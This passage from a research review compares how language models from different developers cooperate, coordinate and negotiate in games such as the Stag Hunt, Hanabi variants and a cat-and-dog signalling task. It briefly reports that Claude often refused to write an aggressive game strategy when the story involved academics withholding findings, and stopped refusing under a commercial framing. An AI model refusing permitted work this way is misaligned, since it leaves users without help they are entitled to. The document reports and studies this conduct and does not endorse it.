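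Both models treated "neutral" as almost the same as "cooperative", and their neutral and cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in nearly every round. They differed more over "aggressive". Against cooperative strategies, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated 26% of the time and Claude's 15%. Claude's strategies also often compared their own running total with the opponent's, which ChatGPT-4o's did not. This suggests Claude was more inclined to see the game as a contest, although beating an opponent is a different goal from scoring many points. Claude's extra aggression didn't earn it more points. Its aggressive strategies averaged 1.42 points a round against its cooperative ones, while ChatGPT-4o's averaged 2.09 against its own.

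The prompt's setting also affected whether Claude complied. One style of prompt disguised the game as a story, and the first draft included academics who could share findings with a colleague or withhold them. Claude frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for that version. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

They then simulated competition in populations of 12, in which successful players gradually replaced others until only one attitude was left. With the standard prompt and equal starting numbers of each attitude, the aggressive attitude took over in 14% of runs with ChatGPT-4o and 4% with Claude, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the 12 players started as aggressive, it took over in 66% of runs with ChatGPT-4o and 36% with Claude. Each population ran on only one model, so the study can't show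 how an aggressive ChatGPT-4o strategy would have affected cooperative Claude ones.

### When the prompt names both interests

In the Willis experiments, each model is told to be either collective or selfish. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, instead mention both the individual's interest and the group's and let the model decide how to weigh them. Their 225 agents choose where to live in a city of nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50.

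An agent's reward depends on how full its neighbourhood is. It rises steadily to 1 as the neighbourhood becomes half full, then falls to 0.5 when it is full. The best arrangement for everyone is 25 agents in each neighbourhood. But the reward drops faster below half full than above it. A neighbourhood that is 40% full gives a reward of 0.8 and one that is 60% full gives 0.9, so agents can gain by leaving a quiet area for a crowded one, even when the move makes the city worse off overall. The prompt described both the personal reward and the collective reward, which is the sum over all residents, but assigned no weights to them.

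Two agents running on different models made opposite choices when their own reward conflicted with the city's total. An o1-mini agent moved to raise its own reward from 0.96 to 0.98, although it had calculated that the city's total would fall from 210.40 to 208.96. It explained that it valued its personal satisfaction. A DeepSeek-R1 agent gave up 0.02 of its own reward to raise the total from 213.36 to 214.76.

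Li and colleagues sort the models into two types. Societies of "Altruistic Optimizers" (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1) reached the best possible total. Societies of "Adaptive Egoists" (o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B) fell short, reaching 86% to 93% of it under the main prompt. The egoists are called "adaptive" because a public message board, where agents could post and like messages, was supposed to make them more altruistic.

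The split persisted across three versions of the prompt. The main version mentioned other residents' decisions as something to consider. Another left this out, and the third kept it and added an instruction to think about how the agents' choices would affect other people's. The optimisers reached 100% under all three, with or without the message board. This is good evidence of a stable difference between models, but it doesn't settle whether such a stable tendency counts as interpretation. All three prompts used the same reward formulas, so they are only a limited test of the effect of rewording the goal.

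The egoist type is less convincing. Without the message board, Qwen2.5-7B never made a move that Li and colleagues classify as egoistic, under any of the prompts. Between 33% and 62% of its actions harmed both itself and the city, which looks more like incompetence than selfishness. The o1-mini society rose from 86% to 94% of the best total under the third prompt, also without the board. The board hardly affected the o3-mini society's total, and under the third prompt o3-mini's share of egoistic actions rose from 26% to 64% when agents could use it.

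Li and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models they tested, to analyse the agents' reasoning, so their accounts of what motivated each type deserve some caution, though the totals don't depend on that analysis. Because every society ran on a single model, the study doesn't show whether a few egoists would have disrupted a city of optimisers.

### How often models split over values

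All of these experiments use a few words and a few games. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested a far wider range of requests. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that force a trade-off between the two values in a pair. One such request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The assistant can't fully do what the user asks and also protect the business from a bad decision.

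Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios (73%), and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000 (23%).

These percentages don't apply to ordinary instructions, since Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to be difficult and wrote extra versions in which the user already leans towards one value. With 12 models, there are also 66 pairs that might disagree. Because the score uses one answer per model, some of the disagreements could come from variation between runs of the same model.

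Models from different developers did differ consistently, however. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. For other values, such as business effectiveness, the developer did not reliably predict how often a model expressed the value, and some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others.

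Models from a single developer disagreed too. Zhang and colleagues found over 26,000 distinct scenarios in which five OpenAI models gave strongly differing answers. Some of these scenarios exposed conflicts in OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. For instance, an assistant should assume that users have good intentions, but it should also withhold dangerous information. These principles conflict when a request for such information might come from a legitimate researcher.

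In the most direct test of interpretation, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full OpenAI specification and the same 5,000 answers, and asked each model to judge whether each answer complied. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the answers, compared with about 51% if they had flagged answers at random at those rates (original arithmetic). Gemini and o3 agreed on 76.8%. The three judges together scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

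Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification rather than from mistakes. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied a detailed one. Two judges applied the same requirement to be factual, but o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. o3 was the stricter judge in another case, where a user asked for financial information. It objected because the answer had no disclaimer, while Claude found the answer acceptable.

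## Can different models settle on the same convention without talking?

o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet could each judge the science curriculum without needing the other to agree. In a pure coordination game, agreement is the whole task. The players share one score, so nobody has a reason to cheat, but a sensible choice is worthless if the partner makes a different sensible choice.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains that earlier research on trained programs assumed players can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for actions and observations. Language models share labels, but the evidence is mixed on how much this helps. Hayler and colleagues found that leading models often fail even in tiny games, while Aharon and colleagues found that models often match or beat people at choosing the same option.

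### Why Alice should remove the wall

Hayler and colleagues gave their agents the objective in words. The prompts explain that an agent will play with independently developed partners, and tell it to aim for a high score with them. The prompt for code agents even warns that incompatible conventions are a common cause of failure. (The results in this section come from prompts without the coordination-friendly definition, a short shared text of general principles that the researchers also tested.)

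In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can signal with the light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Bob then guesses, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can instead bail, which ends the game and gives the pair 1 point. Bob can also bail instead of guessing, which adds half a point to the pair's score.

Removing the wall guarantees a score of 5. If Alice uses the light instead, and Bob reads it as she intended with probability p, the expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, which is more than 5 only if p is above 75%. If Bob is equally likely to use either code, the expected score is 0, and Alice would do better even by bailing (original arithmetic).

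This argument depends on the two codes being about equally likely. Their payoffs are identical, but the wording might make one more likely. If "light on" suggested "cat" to four partners out of five, Alice would be right to signal. The game therefore tests whether models share such an association and, if they don't, whether they notice.

### Two natural conventions

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It considered the wall, which offered a safe 5 points, but decided that a possible 10 was much better. It switched the light on to mean "cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 took the light as naturally meaning "dog", reasoning that a light is an active warning. It guessed "dog" without considering the half point for bailing, and the pair lost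 10 points.

Both models took their shared score and their partner into account, and Gemini even identified its code as arbitrary. But each acted as if the other would make the same association it did.

In the first set of mixed pairings, with ten games each, scores were well below the safe 5. Gemini 3 Pro did well when paired with itself because it always used the same code. Hayler and colleagues tested how the other models played by prompting each one 100 times from the same position. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw. Bob could therefore learn nothing about the animal from the light, and could do no better than bail even if he knew their habit.

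Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think played as the theory recommends. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they bailed when they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse, even though it has roughly a trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as Qwen3-14B.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with a slightly different set of models, playing five games per pairing. These are the average scores:

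| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in every game as Alice, so it apparently always removed the wall, although Gemini 3 Pro had favoured the light. Same-model pairs averaged 4.5 points and mixed pairs 2.9. The difference of 1.6 has a standard error of about 1.4, so these games alone are weak evidence that mixed pairs do worse (original arithmetic). They are better evidence that very few pairings are reliable unless Alice plays safe.

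### Small changes in the prompt

Removing the wall guaranteed 5 points, but GPT-5.2 almost stopped doing it when the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. Instead, it switched the light on for both animals, so its copy could not use the light to tell them apart, and the expected score was about zero. Trusting a copy could be a good strategy for a model that always chooses the same code, with a different signal for each animal, because two copies should then score 10.

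Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also became less careful. When they saw a dog, they removed the wall around 50% of the time, down from over 95%, and as Bob they guessed more often instead of bailing. Hayler and colleagues conclude that the agents behave as if they had a consistent idea of the natural convention, though they don't. Agents running on the same model therefore may not share a convention.

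Changes that left the payoffs the same also affected how the agents played. When the options were a red light and a blue light instead of on and off, the GPT models removed the wall more often, perhaps because neither colour seemed to be the obvious signal, which made the ambiguity easier to see. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also bailed more often as Alice, and even more often in the German translation of the game. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini played badly in every version.

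Translation could matter in practice, since two agents might visit the same website in different languages. Many agents tried to coordinate by alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English. The order is reversed in German, where "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

An appendix covers three newer models and varies how much reasoning each does before acting. This table shows how often they removed the wall as Alice:

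| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning made a large difference to Claude Opus 5 but little to GPT-5.6 Sol, which removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. These figures measure caution rather than success, because a model that signals most of the time could still score well with its own copies if its code is consistent. That would be no reason to expect it to score well with a different model.

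Extra reasoning seemed to hurt two smaller models. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points at low effort and 0.9 at high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 1.2 to 0.4, well within the margin of error. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, these models were more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume their partner would follow it.

### Failures in nine tasks

The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast on nine tasks, pairing each model with a copy of itself. They counted a game as a coordination failure if the score was at or below a threshold, such as zero in the cat-and-dog game.

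| Task | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Use or avoid an ambiguous signal | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Develop a code over ten rounds of a similar game | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | Do the same when Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a hidden card through the choice of move | 23% | 10% |
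| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same when two codes work equally well | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where there is room for one | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose matching cells in an 11-by-11 grid | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever when each sees different numbers | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues describe the failure rates as high in seven of the nine tasks, all except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers, but their standard is strict because the tasks are so simple. Grok's 4% in Ad-Hoc Conventions is two failures in 50 games, and it averaged 96 points out of 100, compared with the 50 it would have earned by revealing the answer every round. The failures in the seven tasks therefore range from occasional lapses to a model that loses points in more than half its games. Both players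 ran on the same model, so none of these failures is a disagreement between model families.

In a small version of Hanabi, with three colours and three ranks, two models from different families failed in a way that resembled the failure in the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro told GPT-5.2 which of its cards were 1s, to get it to play the red 1 it had just drawn. The hint also covered an older yellow 1, which was useless because the pair had already played a yellow 1. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would never hint at a useless card, a convention that many human players follow. It played the yellow 1 and lost the team's only life, so they scored zero.

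### Programs that only work with themselves

Code agents write their whole strategy in advance. Five models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) each wrote six programs per task. The table shows average scores in the five tasks that offer a safe option:

| Task | Same program in both roles | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models | Safe score |
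|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 |

In the cat-and-dog game, separate programs by Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 10 with each other, and those by GPT-5.2 averaged 9.5. With programs by other models, Gemini's averaged −1.6 and GPT's −3.0. These two models are a real case of the pattern in the invoice example, since each agrees with itself but not with others. Claude Opus 4.5's programs did worse with each other (−7.5 on average) than with those of other models (1.2), although the −7.5 comes from only three pairs of programs.

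The agents' explanations show that different models can find different rules "natural". In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice has to tell Bob whether the correct lever is blue or red by showing him a square or a circle. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the names alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the first answer, then used a square for "same as last time" and a circle for "changed". If the Grok and Gemini programs follow these descriptions and never adapt, the pair would guess wrong in all ten rounds and score −100 (this report's calculation).

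The cat-and-dog programs had similar trouble with the light. Some agents put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so the light being on meant "cat". Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so the light being on meant "dog".

The Narrow Tunnel is based on a video of two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and each tried to give way. Claude Opus 4.5's program makes the player heading right wait, while GPT-5.2's program has that player go first. Paired together, the two programs would both wait or both try to enter, depending on which side each starts on, and neither would get through.

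Mixing models sometimes helped. In Permuted Levers, two players who each copy the other's last choice keep swapping and never match, so exactly one of them should copy. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.3 matches in ten rounds when one program played both roles, but 6.2 when paired with programs by other models. The same benefit appears in the invented threshold game, where a group does better if its members behave differently.

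Hayler and colleagues report that, overall, the code agents seemed more likely than the text agents to rely on fragile codes, although the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

### When meaning competes with payoff

The two versions of Tiny Hanabi show when shared words help. Each player has a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player plays A, B or C, and the second sees that move and replies. If both play B, they always score 8. To score 10 every time, they need the first player's move to reveal that player's hidden card.

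In the Fixed version, the first player can use A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either code, so traditional methods that ignore labels get only the safe score of 8. The language models mostly chose A for 1 and C for 2, because A and 1 both come first. Paired programs by different models averaged 9.5, better than the safe score and no worse than pairs by the same model.

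In the original version, only the reverse code, with A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10, so the best code now differs from the one that follows alphabetical order. GPT-5.2 wrote a program that used the best code. Claude Opus 4.5 chose A for card 1 and B for card 2, which it called natural. That code would average 9 if both partners used it. Programs by different models averaged 6.5, so they would have done better to ignore the signals and play B.

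Hayler and colleagues designed two more games around this conflict. In the Semantic Selection Game, one lever pays 1.01 and another pays slightly less but is marked with a big red arrow. Partners could reasonably coordinate on either, and a model can't tell from an instruction to maximise the joint score which one its partner will notice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. In the Semantic Convention Game, matching A with 1, B with 2 and so on pays 1, while a less obvious matching pays 1.01. Claude chose the obvious matching in three of six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the highest payoff.

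Meaning was a much better guide in the Hint-Guess game. A hinter shows one of its own cards to tell a guesser which card in the guesser's hand is the target. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. The hinter can show 3C to indicate 2B, even though the two cards have nothing in common, because it would have shown 1A to indicate 1A.

Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast) played this game with one another as text agents. They won every game in three types of situation and 92% of games in a fourth, which combined this kind of inference with partial similarity between cards. So models from different families can coordinate without an agreed code when ordinary reasoning about language leads them to the same answer.

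Even here, a model could interpret a simple signal in an overly complicated way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once showed a 1C to indicate the guesser's own 1C. The guesser, Grok 4.1 Fast, sorted both hands, noted that 1C was second in Claude's, and guessed 2A, the second card in its own. Code agents regularly used schemes like this and did badly.

### Focal points where models match people

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions with no hidden information and nothing to signal. Half the questions came from Amsterdam and half from Nottingham, and about 50 people had answered them in experiments published in 2010. A player might have to choose between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

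The instructions came in three versions. In "pick", the model chose any option. In "guess", it guessed what a partner would choose. In "coordinate", both players got points only if they chose the same option. For the last two, the prompt identified the partner as another language model. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The main sample contains seven open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and gpt-oss lines. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro appear in an appendix.

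Aharon and colleagues multiply the coordination index, the chance that two random players match, by the number of options, so that about 1 is what random choices would produce and, with five options, 5 is perfect agreement. The averages for two families were:

| Questions and instruction | Humans | Llama 70B models | Qwen 72B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
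| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Within each family, the models did about as well as people or better. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions when the task was to guess or coordinate. Using models from one family improved coordination because their answers were less diverse, as the formula for the cross-play gap would lead us to expect. The researchers also say that people did better than even single families on the Nottingham questions, but their published averages put Llama ahead of people in both tasks.

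The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the human sample consists of about 50 different people, while each family's score comes from repeated runs of two or three closely related models. When half the answers to the "coordinate" questions came from people and half from gpt-oss-120b, the index was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

The models also agreed a good deal without being asked to. Asking people to coordinate rather than just pick raised their index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The gains were 0.22 and 0.29 for Llama, and about 0.15 both times for Qwen (original arithmetic). So the models' agreement seems to come mostly from shared default preferences, whereas people change their answers to match a partner.

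Some of the Nottingham questions show what people noticed and the models missed:

- Most people who had to coordinate chose Saturday night from the list of times, while the models split between two answers. (A prompt about local culture fixed this.)
- People favoured Florida over Colorado, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. The models tended to take whichever option came first, often on the grounds that another language model would do the same. The order was random, so this helps only if both players see the same list.
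- Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed that a partner would choose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.
- People overwhelmingly chose "win money" from a list of prizes, for an index of 4.33, which means that two of them would match 87% of the time. The models most often chose "win chocolate", and their index of 2.71 corresponds to a 54% chance of matching.

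These choices can all be explained, and the only prime in a list really is unique. But lists usually contain several options that stand out for different reasons. On the Nottingham questions, people used a range of these cues, while gpt-oss-120b mostly chose options that were central in some way.

Aharon and colleagues also found no clear improvement, and sometimes a decline, when they raised the reasoning effort of the gpt-oss models from low to medium and high. The logs of gpt-oss-120b often contained longer and longer arguments that ended with the first option on the list. This fits the results for GPT-5 mini in the cat-and-dog game but not those for Claude Opus 5, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the model.

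In a game where the players' interests partly conflict, gpt-oss-120b did well with human partners. Without talking, two players each assign every disc on a board to one player or the other, and both lose points for each disc they disagree about. When the model was paired with recorded human choices, the pair scored about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two humans. Here a larger model did clearly better than a smaller one, though more reasoning again made little difference.

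### Five developers and 75 prompts

An informal forum post, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, describes a more direct test of models from different developers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 75 short prompts, such as "An island" or "A surprising word". The system prompt explained that they were playing with other AI models and would earn a point for each one that gave exactly the same answer.

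On each prompt, a model could match up to four others. GPT-5 matched 1.84 on average, Claude and Grok 1.71 each, DeepSeek 1.69 and Gemini 1.64. Two models therefore gave the same answer about 43% of the time (calculated here from those averages). The prompts had no list of options, so this is far above chance, but the author had expected more.

All five models chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10 and answered "A minor lake" with "pond". Four chose Springfield as a minor town in the USA. Four named North Korea as the worst country, while Claude answered "None". Grok named itself when asked for an AI model, and answered "llama" when asked for an animal, while the others said "dog" or "cat".

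The post has not been peer-reviewed, and its results are only suggestive. The author made up the prompts quickly and did not compare the models with humans. The models never played with copies of themselves, so we can't calculate a cross-play gap. One reader suspected that some prompts were confusing, since the five answers to "A rich man" included "If I were a Rich Man" and "nothing". The author replied that the models' reasoning showed they understood the task.

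Another commenter argued that the matches came from shared bias, not reasoning about the other players. The author replied by quoting Claude's reasoning about "An island", in which it looked for a "schelling point answer" that other models would converge on, although the prompt never used the term. This shows Claude was trying to coordinate, but not that trying helped. To test that, the author suggested giving the models the same prompts without mentioning points or partners. Aharon and colleagues' "pick" instruction is close to that control, and under it their Llama and Qwen models scored about 90% as high as they did under the "coordinate" instruction (calculated for this report).

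## What happens in mixed groups whose members' interests partly conflict?

In a pure coordination game, two models have the same goal even when they fail to match. When each agent has its own score, its partners may have reasons not to cooperate, so it has to judge their incentives as well as their conventions.

The Stag Hunt involves only a mild conflict of interest. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a version in which four players simultaneously choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. A player who is certain the others will hunt the stag gains nothing by switching to hare, so the risk comes from doubt about what the others will do. Hunting the stag gives a higher expected score only if the chance that all three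 others will do so is above 30%. If they decide independently and are equally likely to hunt the stag, each must be more than about 67% likely to do so (original arithmetic).

### One word in the Stag Hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou ran a pilot study with groups of four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) and groups made up of two same-family pairs. Every agent had the same written objective, to maximise its personal score. In some games, each agent could first broadcast one word. The cooperation rates were:

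| Group | No messages | One word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 100% |

The conference version, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), gives 48.3% and 50% for the games with messages, about half as high. The payoffs support the higher figures. With messages, agents in the two-pair groups earned 30 points each, the most possible in three rounds, so all of them must have hunted the stag in every round. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up study, also cites 96.7%.

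The most successful message was "stag", which made up 73% of the words sent in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to the fact that neither word names an action.

The pilot had no group of four agents on the same model, so there is no self-play score to show whether mixing families lowered the scores in the column without messages. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 might also have scored 0%. The 0% also doesn't prove that the models disagreed, because they may all have judged the stag too risky. The 52.2% may also depend on which families formed the pairs.

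The communication condition also differed in its prompt, which told agents to send a word that would "help you coordinate with others". That wording may have encouraged cooperation apart from the messages themselves.

All four models date from 2024. Madmoun and Lahlou also report that cooperation rose from 0% to 100% with messages when they used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, but their public goods game included punishment. It also quadrupled the pot and split it among four players, so contributors got back every token they put in (original arithmetic), and players' interests conflicted much less than in an ordinary public goods game.

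### Two responses to betrayal

El Mir and colleagues had the same four models play a five-round Stag Hunt with one-word messages, running 20 games per condition. Without a scripted player, all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. In another condition, a script replaced one randomly chosen agent and always announced "stag" but hunted the hare.

In the first round, 98% of the other agents hunted the stag, but in the second only 43% did. The group could never catch a stag with the script in place, so once this became clear, an agent could earn more points by switching to hares. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently in every game. Qwen did so in only two of 15 games, and Llama in three of 13. El Mir and colleagues call Mixtral and DeepSeek "Defection-Prone", and Qwen and Llama "Cooperation-Persistent".

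The Defection-Prone agents averaged 2.42 points a round, and the Cooperation-Persistent agents averaged 0.45. By this report's own arithmetic, an agent that hunts the stag once and the hare four times would average 2.4, so the Defection-Prone agents played almost exactly as the payoffs favor. After four failed hunts, a Qwen agent still thought that the friendly words "might indicate a growing trust among the players". All the models mentioned payoffs in more than 90% of their explanations, so they seem to have differed in how they judged the risk or their partners rather than in whether they noticed the incentives.

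The two types can work together when nothing arouses suspicion, as the 77% shows. They usually failed to coordinate in a condition with no scripted player, where the prompt told each agent that it could see only its two neighbours' words. Llama hunted the stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but Mixtral did so only 7% of the time and DeepSeek 8%. All four hunted it together in 5% of rounds. In most of the other rounds, Llama and Qwen gave up a safe 3 points for a hunt that Mixtral and DeepSeek did not join.

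When El Mir and colleagues hid the same words without telling the agents, every agent hunted the stag every time. The researchers conclude that reasoning about hidden information, not the loss of information, destroys cooperation. However, the prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt that disclosed the restriction told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The silent prompt left out the number of players and hid some past moves. Even when every word was visible, all four agents hunted the stag in 70% of rounds with the disclosing prompt and 100% with the silent one, so the wording itself probably had some effect.

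The types therefore depend partly on how the prompt presents the game, and they can also vary with group size. GPT-4o was Defection-Prone in two sets of four-player games, but it switched permanently in only 5 of 11 five-player games and 5 of 16 six-player games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in all 17 four-player games but in only 8 of 14 six-player games. The original four models kept the same type at every group size they played in.

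### When mixed pairs negotiate better

Mixing model families can also help when interests conflict. In a negotiation game from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), mixed pairs often did better than two copies of either model.

Two agents buy materials from a shared stock, for example 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has its own budget and three private projects, which turn particular combinations of materials into points. Each agent can send up to five messages before they place their orders separately. If the combined order for any material exceeds the stock, both get nothing for that round. A game lasts four rounds, and each agent is prompted to maximise its own total reward.

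Yao and colleagues measure conflict with a compatibility ratio, which is the most the two agents can earn together divided by the sum of what each could earn with the stock to itself. Suppose each could earn 20 points alone. If they can earn 40 together, the ratio is 1 and neither has to give up anything. If they can earn only 20 together, the ratio is 0.5 and at least one of them must earn far less than it could alone.

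Joint efficiency is the number of points a pair actually earns as a share of the best joint total. A pair that earns 15 points when 20 are possible has a joint efficiency of 75%. These are the averages:

| Pair | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% |
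| Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen and Sonnet | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% |

For Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini, the cross-play gap is about minus 14 percentage points at the highest level of conflict and minus 5 when their goals are fully compatible (original arithmetic). Every mixed pair beat the average of its two models' self-play scores at every ratio, but this didn't always mean that both models gained from being mixed. At ratios of 0.8 and 1, GPT-5 Mini did better with its own copy than with Qwen.

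Yao and colleagues suggest that diverse behaviour helps agents coordinate when their goals conflict, and that individual ability matters more when they don't. Their results at a ratio of 0.5 offer a way to test this. The last column below is original arithmetic, the joint efficiency divided by the share of rounds that were not void:

| Pair | Void rounds | Rounds with the best joint result | Efficiency when not void |
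|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 22.7% | 38.4% | 88% |
| Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 27.5% | 91% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 38.8% | 32.5% | 93% |
| Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini | 10.6% | 34.4% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen | 16.9% | 31.9% | 89% |
| Qwen and Sonnet | 29.4% | 21.9% | 90% |

In rounds that counted, every pair earned around 90% of the maximum. Sonnet with GPT-5 Mini did better overall almost entirely because it avoided void rounds. The pair didn't find better plans, and it reached the best joint result slightly less often than two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

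This partly fits the diversity explanation, since two copies of a model may be more likely to compete for the same material. But having different models was not enough. Qwen and Sonnet had almost as many void rounds as two copies of Sonnet, and both pairs that clearly improved included GPT-5 Mini.

A pair may do best when one agent insists and the other gives way, but the evidence is mixed. Sonnet accepted 44% of explicit proposals, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 Mini 21%, and the pair with the largest gap, Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini, had the fewest void rounds. The other two pairs had similar gaps but different void rates. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen, 11 points apart, had a void rate of 16.9%, while Qwen and Sonnet, 12 points apart, had one of 29.4%. Each figure also comes from only 40 games. A better test would give two copies of one model different bargaining styles and see whether they clash less.

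Joint efficiency is also limited as a measure because nobody told the agents to maximise it. An agent pursuing its own reward may reasonably reject a plan that raises the pair's total reward but lowers its own. Over four rounds, two self-interested agents could take turns getting the better deal, but they almost never did so throughout a game. They sometimes split a material equally instead, even when their projects called for unequal shares, which happened in 15.9% of rounds for Sonnet's pairs and 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini's.

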